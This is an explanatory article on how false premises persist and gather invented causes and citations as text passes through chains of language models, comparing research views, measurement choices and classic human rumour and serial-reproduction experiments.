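# False premises and invented supporting detail in chains of language models

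## False premises, model chains and invented support

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Developers often connect several models in a chain, in which one model's output becomes another's input. For example, one model may gather material, another analyse it and a third write it up. A false premise is an untrue statement presented to a model as fact by a user, a document or another model. A later model in the chain may drop the false premise, correct it or repeat it. It may also add an invented cause, date or study, which makes the premise look better founded than it did at the start.

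### How a model continues a text

Given the words "so long and thanks for", a language model assigns a probability to every word that could follow, with a high probability for "all" and a very low one for "of". It selects a word, adds it to the text and computes new probabilities from the longer text. (The units are actually tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Answering a question works the same way. After "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" the word "Charles" is probable, and after "Charles" is added, "Darwin" is probable. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call this conditional generation, because each new token depends on the prompt and on the tokens the model has already produced.

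A false premise in a prompt influences a model's continuation as any other text does. Suppose a user asks why a bridge closed in 2018, when it closed in 2021. The model could plausibly give a reason for a 2018 closure or correct the date, and training may have made the correction more likely. Knowing that the model predicts text is therefore not enough to tell which it will do. But the text a model receives has no built-in mark that separates checked sentences from guesses, so only additional tokens, such as a hedge or a citation, can distinguish them.

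A model's guesses often look like facts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that some facts follow no pattern, so a model that learns the general distribution of language will get some of them wrong even if its training text contains no errors. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthday facts wrong after its first stage of training. They add that later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a model scores better on average by guessing than by answering "I don't know".

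The uncertainty behind a guess is lost when the text is passed to the next model. A model that finds two dates almost equally likely still has to write one of them, and the next model receives the same characters it would have received from a confident choice. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, use the term "confidence laundering" for cases where a fragile decision arrives in a clean form and later components rely on it more than they should. A later model can still notice that a date conflicts with other evidence, but this is a new estimate and does not recover the first model's uncertainty. Attaching a confidence score helps only partly. *LProp* (2026) points out that a bare score omits the alternatives a later step would need to revise the decision, while a full description of them makes every later input longer.

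### Relay, pipeline, discussion, recirculation

How much a later model can check, and how much it has reason to add, depends on the shape of the chain.

In a relay, each model only has to retell, summarise or translate a text and pass it on. This requires no new facts, so comparing each text with the one before it reveals most additions.

Each model in a pipeline has a different job. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a pipeline for financial reports in which a researcher extracts figures, an analyst computes changes and ratios, a writer turns them into prose and a reviewer checks the prose for consistency. Each model after the first sees only the previous model's text, without source documents, confidence scores or provenance (the record of where a claim came from and which models passed it on). Because some models, such as the analyst, have to add new content,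 it is harder to tell a legitimate addition from an invented one. Other sequential chains pass on more information. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, gave every model the original prompt and all earlier outputs.

Models in a discussion exchange messages, often over several rounds. Singh and Pawar distinguish debate from their pipeline because debaters all start from the same factual material, whereas each model in a pipeline sees only its predecessor's output. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, draw such systems as a graph, with an arrow from one model to another if the first's output enters the second's input. A relay is a single line of arrows, while a discussion has arrows in both directions, so a claim can come back to the model that first made it in another model's words.

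Generated text can recirculate without a designed chain, when someone publishes or stores it and other models later use it as source material. Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, simulates this with models that write short articles from a mixture of accurate and inaccurate accounts. The finished articles then become part of the source material for the next round.

### A bridge with the wrong closing date

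Suppose that a fictional bridge, Aldry Bridge, closed to traffic on 4 May 2021 and that its replacement opened on 4 May 2023. A note gives the opening date correctly but puts the closure in 2018. The first of four models receives the note, and each later model receives only the previous model's output.

| Step | Text | What the step adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aldry Bridge closed on 4 May 2018. Its replacement opened on 4 May 2023, so drivers went five years without a bridge. | Derived error (five years) |
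| 2 | Aldry Bridge closed on 4 May 2018 because rust had weakened its deck. Drivers went five years without a bridge. | Elaboration (the rust) |
| 3 | According to a county engineering report, Aldry Bridge closed on 4 May 2018 because rust had weakened its deck. Drivers went five years without a bridge. | Fabricated corroboration (the report) |
| 4 | Several sources confirm that Aldry Bridge closed on 4 May 2018 because of rust. Drivers went five years without a bridge. | Fabricated corroboration (more sources) |

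The false date appears in all four texts. That is survival, and it requires nothing except copying.

The five-year figure is a derived error, meaning a conclusion that follows correctly from a false premise. The true gap is two years, but the first model invented nothing and subtracted correctly, so a reviewer who tests its reasoning will find no fault in it. If someone corrects the date in the note and runs the chain again, the result will be two years. The rust is not based on anything in the note, so there is no reason to expect that correcting the date will remove it.

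The rust is an elaboration, a new detail that fits the false premise but was in no input. Singh and Pawar give an illustration in which a derived error and an elaboration share one sentence. The researcher's text puts Boeing's cost of goods sold at $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The analyst computes a rise of 8.3 per cent from it, and the writer reports that rise as "reflecting supply chain disruptions". The percentage is the derived error, since it was calculated from the false figure, and the disruptions are the elaboration, since no input mentioned them.

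An elaboration can happen to be true, since the deck of a closed bridge may well have rusted. Xie and colleagues distinguish faithfulness, which is judged by comparing a detail with the inputs, from factuality, which is judged by comparing it with the world. The five years are faithful to the inputs but false. The rust is an elaboration, so it is unfaithful, at least where the task was to stick to the supplied text, and whether it is true is unknown.

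Fabricated corroboration is invented material that a text presents as evidence for the premise, whereas elaboration only adds detail to the story. If step 3 had said only that engineers inspected the bridge before it closed, that would be elaboration. Instead, it cites a report as evidence for the date. Step 4 then mentions "several sources", although the date still comes from a single mistaken note.

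### What to count at each step

Researchers mostly count atomic claims, each a single checkable statement. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, define their version as a short sentence conveying one piece of information. They found whole sentences too coarse because those in ChatGPT's biographies of people held 4.4 such facts on average, and 40 per cent of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. The first sentence of step 2 contains at least two atomic claims, the date and the rust. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) adds that an atomic claim must make sense out of context, so "its deck" has to become "the deck of Aldry Bridge". *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) showed on a fixed set of biographies that different ways of splitting the same text produce different numbers of claims and different scores. Comparing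 steps of a chain therefore requires the same splitting method throughout.

The simplest measure is whether a text contains the false premise. A text can contain a premise without endorsing it, that is, without asserting it as true. For example, "Some accounts say 2018, others 2021" includes the false date but endorses neither date, and "The bridge did not close in 2018" rejects the false claim. Liu records presence (P), rejection (R) and endorsement separately, each as 0 or 1. The main outcome is P × (1 − R), which is 1 when the complete false claim is present and not explicitly rejected. The "Some accounts" sentence scores 1 on this measure and 0 on endorsement, but the next writer still receives the false date.

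The choice between these measures can reverse a finding. Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, studied teams of three models planning a trip, in which the booking agent's instructions named the wrong city. When every member saw the others' messages, an automatic judge flagged far more errors, and Rodrigues at first concluded that one model's error had spread to the rest. Three other judge models then sorted the saved outputs by whether each one asserted a wrong value, attributed it to someone else, gave the correct value or left the matter out. Mentions of wrong values had risen by 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, but assertions of them had changed by −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. The teammates had mostly been reporting the booking agent's mistake, and Rodrigues withdrew the earlier claim. The result comes from ten trials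 with shared messages, run on Claude Haiku 4.5, and no human has yet checked the judges' labels.

A problem with these labels is that invented evidence can lower the endorsement they record. Step 3 of the bridge example gives the date "according to a county engineering report". A judge who follows the labels strictly could change the date's label from asserted to attributed, and endorsement would then fall at the step where the first false evidence appears.

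Checking whether a falsehood is present can also miss errors. Suppose a fifth model shortens the text to "Drivers went five years without a bridge". A search for the false date finds nothing, but the sentence is wrong only because of that date. Xie and colleagues cover such cases by counting what they call adoption. A model adopts a falsehood if its output states it or draws a conclusion that would fail without it. Explicit rejections do not count.

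To measure what a chain adds, someone has to list the claims in each text, remove those that the inputs contained or implied, and count the remaining claims that support the premise. Presence and adoption don't measure this. In the bridge example, the counts of new supporting claims are 0, 1, 1, 1, while presence is 1, 1, 1, 1, so a study that recorded only whether the premise survived would find no change.

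The last basic measure is detectability, the share of known errors that a given checker finds in a given step's text. It depends on the checker as much as on the text. Singh and Pawar ran two checkers on every stage of their pipeline: a GPT-4o judge that had no access to the correct figures and had to rely on plausibility, and a program that matched numbers against reference data.

Shares of this kind can move in the opposite direction from the counts they are based on. Suppose the full article at step 1 contains ten atomic claims, and a reliable record of the bridge supports all but two of them, the date and the five years. By step 4 the article has grown to thirty claims. Seventeen of the twenty new claims are true statements about the river and the builders. The record does not support the other three, which are the rust, the report and the several sources. The checker can look up only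 dates and durations.

| Text | Claims | Unsupported | Unsupported share | Found by checker | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 10 | 2 | 20% | 2 | 100% |
| Step 4 | 30 | 5 | 17% | 2 | 40% |
| Step 1, cut to half its length | 5 | 2 | 40% | 2 | 100% |

The number of unsupported claims more than doubles between steps 1 and 4, while their share falls. In the shortened text in the last row, the unsupported share doubles although the text invents nothing, because the cut removed only true claims. The widely used score of Min and colleagues is also a share, supported claims divided by all claims, and they note that it measures precision and ignores how much a text leaves out. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed in *CORE* how easily padding inflates this score. A biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times can get a perfect score. *Precise Information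 Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) also measures what is lost, by pairing precision with recall, the fraction of the input's claims that reach the output. The shortened bridge text keeps three of the eight true claims.

The same difficulty appears in chains that have been measured. Jamshidi and colleagues averaged a hallucination score over all the claims in each output, with lower values meaning better support. Across 250 chains of three models, the average fell from 0.422 at the first model to 0.272 at the last. They call this attenuation, meaning that false content decreases from step to step. Factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769. This may be because later models not only corrected and softened claims but also deleted or overcorrected them in 15.2 per cent of the transitions. The averages also imply that GPT-5.3 always came first and LLaMA-3-70B always third, since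 each model's mean score equals the mean for its position. Some of the fall in the hallucination score may therefore come from the change of model rather than from passing text along the chain.

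## Four views on what chains do to a falsehood

Jamshidi and colleagues read their falling scores as evidence that later models repair what earlier ones wrote. Singh and Pawar argue nearly the opposite, that each handoff makes an error harder to catch. Liu argues that models may stop asserting a falsehood but keep repeating it. Critics of simulated societies suspect that many such results come from the experimenters' instructions.

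### Chains build on errors

Singh and Pawar argue that a falsehood becomes harder to check as it changes form. A reader can look up a figure copied from a company's accounts. Once an analyst turns that figure into a percentage change, the reader has to work back to the two figures behind it. Once a writer turns the percentage into a remark about rising costs, there may be no number left to check. A reviewer who sees only the finished report can check whether the remark fits the rest of it, but it will fit, because the rest depends on the same wrong figure.

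The same thing could happen to Aldry Bridge. Anyone with a newspaper archive can check the closing date, but to check "five years without a bridge" they have to find two dates and subtract. If a later writer replaced both with "the long closure drained trade from the town", a reader would not know which date to look up.

Singh and Pawar describe this as a process with four states: raw fact, derived figure, narrative and "invisible". They write *s* for the chance that a falsehood gets past a check at a given handoff, and multiply these chances to get the chance that it passes every check:

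P(survival) = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ₋₁

If an error has a one-half chance of surviving each of three handoffs, it will survive all three one time in eight. Adding checks can only lower this probability or leave it unchanged, so the formula alone does not show that errors accumulate. The argument depends on *s* rising along the pipeline, because a check that catches most errors while they are still in figures will miss most of them once they have been turned into narrative. Singh and Pawar therefore want checks between the models, starting at the first handoff.

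This can happen even when no model is careless or hostile. Shi and colleagues add that later models may not object because a filled-in data field looks validated and a complete software command looks ready to run, even if the choice behind it is doubtful. Tone gives little warning either. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that most of the wrong answers it collected from models contained no hedge.

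This argument would hold even if models never invented anything. It explains why a false figure becomes hard to find, but not why a model would make up a study or a witness.

### Chains correct errors

Jamshidi and colleagues describe later models as "corrective filters". Each receives the original question as well as the earlier answers, so it can revise, soften or remove claims that look doubtful. Mixing models should help, since different models are less likely to make the same mistakes.

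In its simplest form, their model of the process is one equation:

hᵢ = α hᵢ₋₁ + δ

Here hᵢ is the hallucination score of the *i*th text, α is the share of the previous score that carries over, and δ is the amount the original prompt adds at every step. If α is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and the first text scores 0.6, the next scores are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.25, and they approach 0.2, which is δ/(1 − α). The first model's errors fade, but the score never reaches zero because every model works from the same imperfect prompt.

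With the same α and δ, a text that starts at 0.1 gets worse, rising to 0.15 at the next step, so the equation predicts correction only when the first text is poor. A falsehood in the first model's answer is part of *h* and can fade, but one in the original prompt is part of δ and enters again at every step. Jamshidi and colleagues assume this form for the equation and leave learning its coefficients from data to future work.

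They acknowledge another risk besides the loss of true details. If a text has drifted away from the question, later models may start from the drifted version. They expect the average error to fall, which is consistent with some individual errors growing.

### Chains keep the detail and withdraw the endorsement

Suppose a briefing took place in Washington. One article reports that some posts place it in Houston and others in Washington, while another article mentions only Washington. Neither endorses the false location, but the first passes it on. Liu's central point is that measuring endorsement doesn't distinguish these two articles.

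Caution can even help the falsehood survive. Once the dispute is part of the story, a writer summarizing it fairly has a reason to mention both sides. The false location can then outlast every article that contained it, because new articles repeat it as old ones drop out of use. Liu therefore tracks the claim rather than the documents that contain it. He suggests that writers ask whether they need the exact detail. Someone debunking the Houston claim does, but a general summary could say only that accounts of the location differ.

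This reasoning applies best where a true account circulates alongside the false one. In the bridge example, the models after the first receive only one closing date, so they have no dispute to report and less reason to withdraw their endorsement.

### The instructions produce the effect

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) critiques studies that use groups of language models to simulate human society. The name stands for six requirements, two of which bear on chains. "Minimal-Control" means that a prompt should not tell models to behave in the way the study claims to discover. For example, one simulation of fake news instructed its models to "demonstrate confirmation bias", which means favouring information that fits what they already believe. If belief in the fake news then spreads, the experiment may only have measured whether the models follow instructions. "Unawareness" means that models should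 not be able to recognise the experiment. Their training text describes many classic studies, so if they recognise one, they may act out the known result.

The critique offers a test for over-control. If an experiment would still run without a certain instruction, but the reported effect would probably disappear, then the instruction is causing the effect.

This could also apply to invented support. A model asked to explain a change has been asked for a cause, whether or not its input contains one. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) told each of five models in a row to write a "concise verified summary", although, as they point out, nobody verified anything. A model that adds words like "confirmed" may simply be following that instruction. Instructions can also hide an effect. When the critics reran a retelling experiment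 without the instruction to be accurate, the messages changed more.

This criticism is aimed at claims about human behaviour, and it explicitly exempts studies of how a group of machines behaves. Working pipelines have instructions too, so if a bank tells its writing model to explain every change in costs and the model invents an explanation, the bank's report still contains an error. The criticism is most damaging when evidence from a single prompt is used to support general claims about what "chains" do.

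### Where the views are compatible

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Suppose a first text contains five false figures and a checker can find all of them. Later models correct three and rewrite the other two as narrative that the checker fails to flag. The number of errors falls from five to two, as Jamshidi and colleagues would expect, but the share of errors the checker can find falls from 100 per cent to zero, as Singh and Pawar would expect. If the two remaining errors now begin with "some analysts suggest", the result also fits Liu's view.

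The chains also differ in what information their models receive. Liu's writers, for instance, keep receiving outside material alongside the earlier articles. Each view could be correct about the kind of chain it describes. The argument about instructions is about what causes errors, so it could be true whether errors increase or decrease along a chain.

Researchers disagree about what happens when someone adds another model to a chain that has no outside checks. Singh and Pawar expect the added model to give the error another chance to become harder to recognise, while Jamshidi and colleagues expect it to provide another round of repair.

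### Five questions that divide them

The first test of these views is whether invented support is already present after one step. If the first model to receive a false premise adds an invented cause or study, and later models only copy it, the fault lies mainly in single models and the chain only passes it on. If the first model only repeats the premise and the support appears later, that favours the view that chains build on errors. Frequent correction at the first step, or at the second when the first fails, would favour the view that chains correct errors. If invention depends on the wording of the request, the instructions are responsible. *Wrong with Confidence* gives some reason to look closely at the first step. It found that when a question left out what it referred to, the models that answered rarely stated their assumptions. A missing reference is not a false premise, but in both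 cases the model has to detect a problem with the question.

It is also unclear whether retelling alone adds detail. If it does, even under a neutral instruction, models build on falsehoods without being asked for new content. If additions appear only when a model has to analyse or explain, the task matters more than the number of steps. Existing relays gave different results. In Cao and Dou's text-only chains, the unsupported share of the text grew from step to step. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) asked each model to share the important parts of a news article with the next, and the article shrank. The two experiments used different models, texts and instructions. If swapping the instructions also swapped the results, that would be strong evidence for the fourth view. Shrinkage alone would not show that chains correct errors, since a model can shorten a text without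 judging whether any of it is true.

A third difference is what later models can see. An experiment could run the same models twice, once with the original source and once without it. If errors fade only when the source is visible, that would explain why Singh and Pawar's findings differ from those of Jamshidi and colleagues. If errors persist even with the source visible, that would strengthen the case that models trust a finished text too much. If models correct errors without any source, they must be drawing on what they learned in training. That would favour the correction view, but perhaps only for familiar subjects such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, which were among Jamshidi and colleagues' topics. Cao and Dou found that additions nearly vanished when each claim was passed along with a record of its source and support. However, those models also had to return the claim in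 a fixed field, which may have encouraged copying. And if the source itself contains the false premise, showing it to every model could make matters worse.

The value of agreement depends on whether the models' errors are independent. If three models are each wrong on a fifth of questions and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together on fewer than one question in a hundred. If the second and third copy the first, that share rises to a fifth. Models that reach the same correct answer before reading each other's work would support the correction view. Models that agree only after reading the same mistaken note would support the view that chains build on errors, because one source would then look like several. Liu makes a similar point about publishers, whose many reports may share a single origin. Jamshidi and colleagues warn that low variation in the models' scores can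 indicate shared failure.

The last question is whether withdrawing endorsement of a falsehood matters if the false detail stays in the text. The direct test is to take a cautious article, replace the false detail with a vague reference, change nothing else and see what the next model writes. If the falsehood then appears less often, the detail was doing harm despite the caution around it. If nothing changes, the next model may be getting the same detail from somewhere else. The caution also has to survive later rewrites. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, found that most of the models they tested raised a text's certainty more often than they lowered it when rewriting. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's relays, hedged texts became firmer and very assertive ones became milder, while hedges and quotations disappeared sooner than place names. If that pattern is general, a reader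 at the end of a long chain could receive the false detail without its original warning.

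## What people add and lose when they pass on a story

Psychologists had people pass stories or descriptions along a chain long before anyone did this with language models. Each person only had to pass on what they received, so these experiments are evidence about whether retelling by itself adds detail. Accounts mostly got shorter in the laboratory, but some rumours outside it gained details that made them look better supported.

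### Bartlett's serial reproduction

In 1932 the Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett published experiments on what he called serial reproduction. One person studied a story, a joke or a picture and reconstructed it from memory. The next person did the same with that reconstruction, and so on down the chain. *A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction* (Xu and Griffiths, 2010) describes his best-known case, in which English speakers retold a Native American folk tale called "The War of the Ghosts". The story became shorter, and people dropped many of its supernatural details or changed them into things familiar in English life. According to Save My Exams' *Key Study*, a revision guide for students, participants soon left out the ghosts.

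In another chain, participants copied from memory an Egyptian hieroglyph that looks like an owl, and the later participants drew a cat. Each drawing was close to the one before it, but the errors tended in the same direction. Bartlett concluded that people reconstruct what they remember, filling it in with what their culture leads them to expect, and that a chain exaggerates this tendency.

Bartlett also asked the same person to recall a story repeatedly over time. Bergman and Roediger report in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?* that earlier attempts to replicate those results had failed. This problem doesn't affect the method of passing a story along a chain of different people, which has become standard.

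### Allport and Postman's rumour experiments

During the Second World War, rumours about military losses and draft evasion spread through the United States. Allport and Postman (1945) tried to reproduce this process in an experiment. They projected a picture, and someone described about twenty of its details to a person who could not see the screen. That person told a second, who told a third, until six or seven people had taken part. Each person was told to report what they had heard as accurately as possible. Allport and Postman tested more than forty groups, including students, soldiers, police officers and schoolchildren.

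In the eleven experiments behind their published curve, about 70 per cent of the original details were gone after five or six tellings, with most of the loss coming early. The last two versions in a chain were usually the most alike, because by then the account was short enough to learn by heart.

Allport and Postman used three terms for the changes. Levelling is the loss of detail that makes an account shorter and simpler. At the average rate, a description with twenty details would keep about six. Sharpening is the greater prominence of the details that remain. In one chain the phrase "a man remonstrating with him" survived every telling, apparently because "remonstrating" is an unusual word. Assimilation is change that makes an account fit what the teller expects or cares about. One picture showed a Red Cross truck loaded with explosives, and participants usually said it carried medical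 supplies. Another showed a white man holding a razor while arguing with a Black man. In more than half of the experiments with that picture, the Black man was holding the razor in the final account. Later writers often misreported these experiments.

Some of Allport and Postman's examples seem to show "elaboration", if that means new detail that fits the story. Participants describing a battle scene added a chaplain, or people who had been killed. One participant, given a muddled account of a subway scene, inferred that there must have been "an accident", and the people after him accepted the accident and made more of it. Allport and Postman rejected the popular idea that rumours grow like snowballs, and said they had no need for a category of elaboration. They counted explanations like the accident as a kind of sharpening, but it plays the same part as the rust in the story of Aldry Bridge.

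They also noticed that the urge to explain was strongest when earlier tellers had distorted the story so much that its parts no longer fitted together. Losing parts of a story can therefore lead people to invent something to connect what remains.

Their curve gives the percentage of the original details that survive, so an invented accident leaves it unchanged. The experiments show that accounts shrink and that people sometimes invent details, but not how much they invent. In the published examples, participants added events and causes, but no witness or document to corroborate them.

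### Rumours that grew

Sociologists who followed rumours through real communities found a different pattern. Shibutani reviews several of these studies in the encyclopedia article *Rumor*. Peterson and Gist (1951) studied the talk that followed the murder of a 15-year-old girl. Suspicion fell on a man who had employed her as a babysitter. People then added that he had been missing from a party at the time of the crime, that there was something to know about his marriage, and that the police were holding things back. Donovan (2007) notes in *How Idle is Idle Talk?* that Peterson and Gist saw "snowballing" where Allport and Postman had seen levelling.

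Festinger and colleagues (1948) described a similar case in a housing project, where residents said that a community worker trying to set up a nursery school was a communist. Details supporting the charge then emerged. This is closer to invented support than anything in the laboratory chains, because the new details gave people reasons to believe the original claim. But the researchers had not planned to study a rumour and relied partly on a questionnaire given to residents afterwards. They had no original text to compare with later versions, and some of the details may have been circulating from the start.

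Rumours outside the laboratory sometimes became more accurate as they spread. Caplow (1947) found many such cases among American soldiers in the South Pacific. The soldiers tried to check what they heard, dropped details that officials denied, and stopped listening to people who had proved unreliable. Donovan asks how, if distortion is inevitable, rumours that later turned out to be true had kept their content intact.

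### Why the laboratory and the field disagree

Allport and Postman listed five ways their experiment differed from ordinary rumour. Participants had an audience, were asked to be accurate, could not ask questions, retold the story almost immediately after hearing it, and had no personal stake in it. Participants without an audience gave on average twice as many details, so the stories shrank partly because people were being cautious.

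Memory is the most obvious explanation for the rest. People in a chain forget some of what they heard, and recall can also change what remains. In *Many Mickles Make a Muckle*, Dallimore, Smith and colleagues (2024) gave participants sixteen faces to learn, each with six personality traits. At the start of every chain, the male and female faces had the same mixture of stereotypically masculine, feminine and neutral traits. Whatever one participant recalled became the material for the next, and no one knew that they were in a chain or tried to communicate anything. Within four steps, the traits recalled for male and female faces had begun to follow gender stereotypes. The effect was modest in the first experiment, which used sixteen chains, and stronger when the faces appeared in a stereotyped occupation.

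So faulty recall is enough to produce assimilation, without any conversation. The experiment cannot explain growth, though, because participants could only match faces with traits from a given set. They could not add a story about why someone was arrogant.

In free conversation, people can add to a story. Listeners can ask why the man left the party, and somebody may offer an answer. They can also object. Shibutani cites Bysow's 1928 observation that rumours become more plausible as they develop, because people challenge details that do not fit and add others that make the story more convincing. Donovan saw something similar in internet newsgroups about crime legends, where sceptics tried to debunk the stories and believers used the objections to produce a more "bulletproof" version. Conversation therefore seems to favour plausible versions. Caplow's soldiers could consult officials, so for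 them a plausible report was also more likely to be true, but people swapping crime legends often had no such check.

However, messages do not always grow when they spread through ordinary conversation. In *Mass Communication and The Study of Rumor*, DeFleur (1962) gave a six-word message to 17 per cent of the housewives in a small community, offered a reward for knowing it and let it spread. It reached 84 per cent of the relevant population. He still found levelling, sharpening and assimilation, although the message was short and people had not been arranged in a chain.

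The number of tellers also matters, partly because it changes what researchers count. Suppose ten neighbours each hear the same six facts about a murder, forget three and add one guess about the suspect. Each neighbour tells a shorter story than they heard, but someone who talks to all ten may hear ten new details. Researchers running a laboratory chain measure the length of one person's account, while those in the field collect everything in circulation. Shibutani likewise says that individual items may become more concise while other reports supplement them.

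More tellers can also protect a message. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that compared learning twice from one person with learning once from each of two people. Transmission was better with two people. If both tellers had the same false detail, this would help preserve it as much as a true one.

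Anxiety is the remaining candidate. Parents in a town with an unsolved murder have reason to care about the rumours they hear, whereas people in a laboratory have no reason to care about a stranger's picture. *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion* (Schachter and Burdick, 1955) came closest to testing this. At a girls' school, the principal abruptly removed four students from class, and the researchers planted a rumour linking the removals to some missing examinations. When the matter was important to the girls, they passed on the planted rumour far more often and came up with far more new ones, but they did not distort the planted rumour at all.

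This is the most informative result of the group because the researchers knew the original wording and varied how much people cared. It suggests that having a stake in a claim makes people add stories around it rather than alter the claim itself. That would explain the murder and housing project cases, where the central accusation stayed the same while people added details around it.

Relays of language models resemble the laboratory chains, since each model has one input and nothing at stake. Discussions and recirculated articles are more like the town, since they have many tellers and chances to object. If the comparison holds, invented support should be more common in discussions and recirculated articles than in relays, although a model might also add it because it was instructed to give an explanation.

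### Why a chain drifts towards what its members expect

*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) gives a mathematical account of this drift. The paper is about how languages change when each generation learns from the one before, but its argument does not depend on what people are learning.

Each learner starts with a prior, which is the probability it gives to each hypothesis before hearing anything. It then hears some data *d* and uses Bayes' rule to work out a posterior, the probability of each hypothesis *h* in the light of that data:

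P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

Here P(d | h) is the chance of hearing *d* if *h* is true, and P(d) is the overall chance of hearing it. The learner samples a hypothesis, meaning it picks one at random in proportion to these posterior probabilities, and uses it to produce new data for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish proved that as the chain grows, the probability that the latest learner picks a given hypothesis approaches that hypothesis's prior probability, whatever the first learner heard. The proof requires that all learners share the same prior and that the chain can get from any hypothesis to any other.

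A case with two versions of a story shows how this works. Say that people give the expected version a prior of 0.8 and the unlikely version 0.2. Someone who believes a version passes it on correctly nine times in ten, and otherwise the listener hears the other one. A listener who hears the expected version will accept it with probability

(0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 0.97

A listener who hears the unlikely version will nevertheless settle on the expected one with probability

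(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31

If the first teller believes the unlikely version, the next person hears it nine times in ten, so the chance that this person ends up with the expected version is 0.9 × 0.31 + 0.1 × 0.97, or about 0.37. Repeating the calculation gives 0.57 after two steps and 0.68 after three. The chance after *n* steps is about 0.8 × (1 − 0.532ⁿ), which approaches 0.80.

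It stops there because the losses and gains cancel at that point. If 80 of 100 tellers believe the expected version, they will on average produce 74 expected reports (72 from believers and 2 by mistake from the others) and 26 unlikely ones. About 72 of the 74 people who hear the expected version accept it, and about 8 of the 26 who hear the unlikely version believe the expected one anyway, so the number of believers is again 80.

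In this model, the original story's influence eventually disappears because the story enters the chain only once, while the prior acts at every step. More accurate transmission delays this loss, but only perfect transmission prevents it. The table shows the chance of finding the expected version in a chain that starts from the unlikely one.

| How learners choose and transmit | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | Limit |
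|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample, 90% accurate | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Sample, 99% accurate | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Sample, always accurate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pick the likelier version, 90% accurate | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The last row comes from a variant in which learners always choose the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. At 90 per cent accuracy they believe whatever they hear, because the message outweighs the prior. Only transmission errors move the chain, and those are equally common in both directions, so it ends at one half. If accuracy fell below 80 per cent, the prior would outweigh the message, and each listener would choose the expected version regardless of what they heard. A small change in how learners choose can therefore have a large effect on where the chain ends.

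Xu and Griffiths applied the same reasoning to Bartlett's method. They treated remembering as an inference from a noisy memory trace, in which people combine what they saw with what such things are usually like. They tested this with simple quantities such as the width of a drawn fish, and the reproductions drifted towards the widths people had come to expect. On this view the bias helps each person, because relying on prior knowledge makes their guess more accurate on average, but it accumulates when one person's guess becomes the next person's evidence.

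### What this implies for invented detail

The same arithmetic can describe the appearance of a new detail. Suppose the unlikely version is "Aldry Bridge closed in 2018" and the expected version is the same sentence with a reason attached. If people expect such reports to give a reason four times in five, and the other numbers are as before, a report without a reason has a 37 per cent chance of gaining one at the first retelling. The model therefore predicts that a story will lose detail if it has more than people expect and gain detail if it has less. "The War of the Ghosts", which is full of unfamiliar events, would lose detail, and a bare report of a murder might gain it. DeFleur's six-word message fits the model less well, because it showed levelling even though it had so little detail to lose.

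The added details should also be ordinary. This agrees with Allport and Postman, who remarked that nobody ever added apple pies or ballet dancers to a battle. Ordinary inventions are hard to spot because they match what readers expect, which gives readers no reason to doubt them.

In this model, retelling moves a story toward what people expect, whether or not it is true. It tends to remove falsehoods that people find surprising and introduce ones that they find natural, such as the razor in the wrong hand. If a listener has no expectation about whether a bridge closed in 2018 or 2021, the prior will not restore the correct year. The theory could be extended to fabricated corroboration. In a kind of writing that usually cites a report, a version that cites one could replace a version that doesn't. Neither Griffiths and Kalish nor Xu and Griffiths tested this extension.

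The model also leaves out the process Donovan described, in which believers add support because somebody has challenged them. Its learners never argue.

### Where language models may differ

People in Bartlett's chain had to work from memory, but a language model has the previous text in its input and can copy it word for word. If each model copies accurately, the second or third row of the table may apply, and a false date could last as long as the chain runs. The prior has more influence when models summarise or rephrase.

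The proof also assumes that every learner has the same prior and learns only from the one before. A chain of different models breaks the first assumption. A pipeline that gives one model different instructions at each step may break it too, because a model asked to write a market analysis is likely to produce different details from one asked to check figures. Jamshidi and colleagues' chains break the second assumption because every model saw the original prompt, so the prompt's influence need not fade.

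It is also unclear whether a language model samples in the required sense. It selects tokens rather than whole hypotheses about what happened, and developers can set it to favour likely tokens more strongly or always take the most likely one. This matters because, in the two-version case, learners who sampled ended at 0.80, while learners who took the likelier version ended at 0.50. A model told to "add useful context" has also not been asked to infer what happened.

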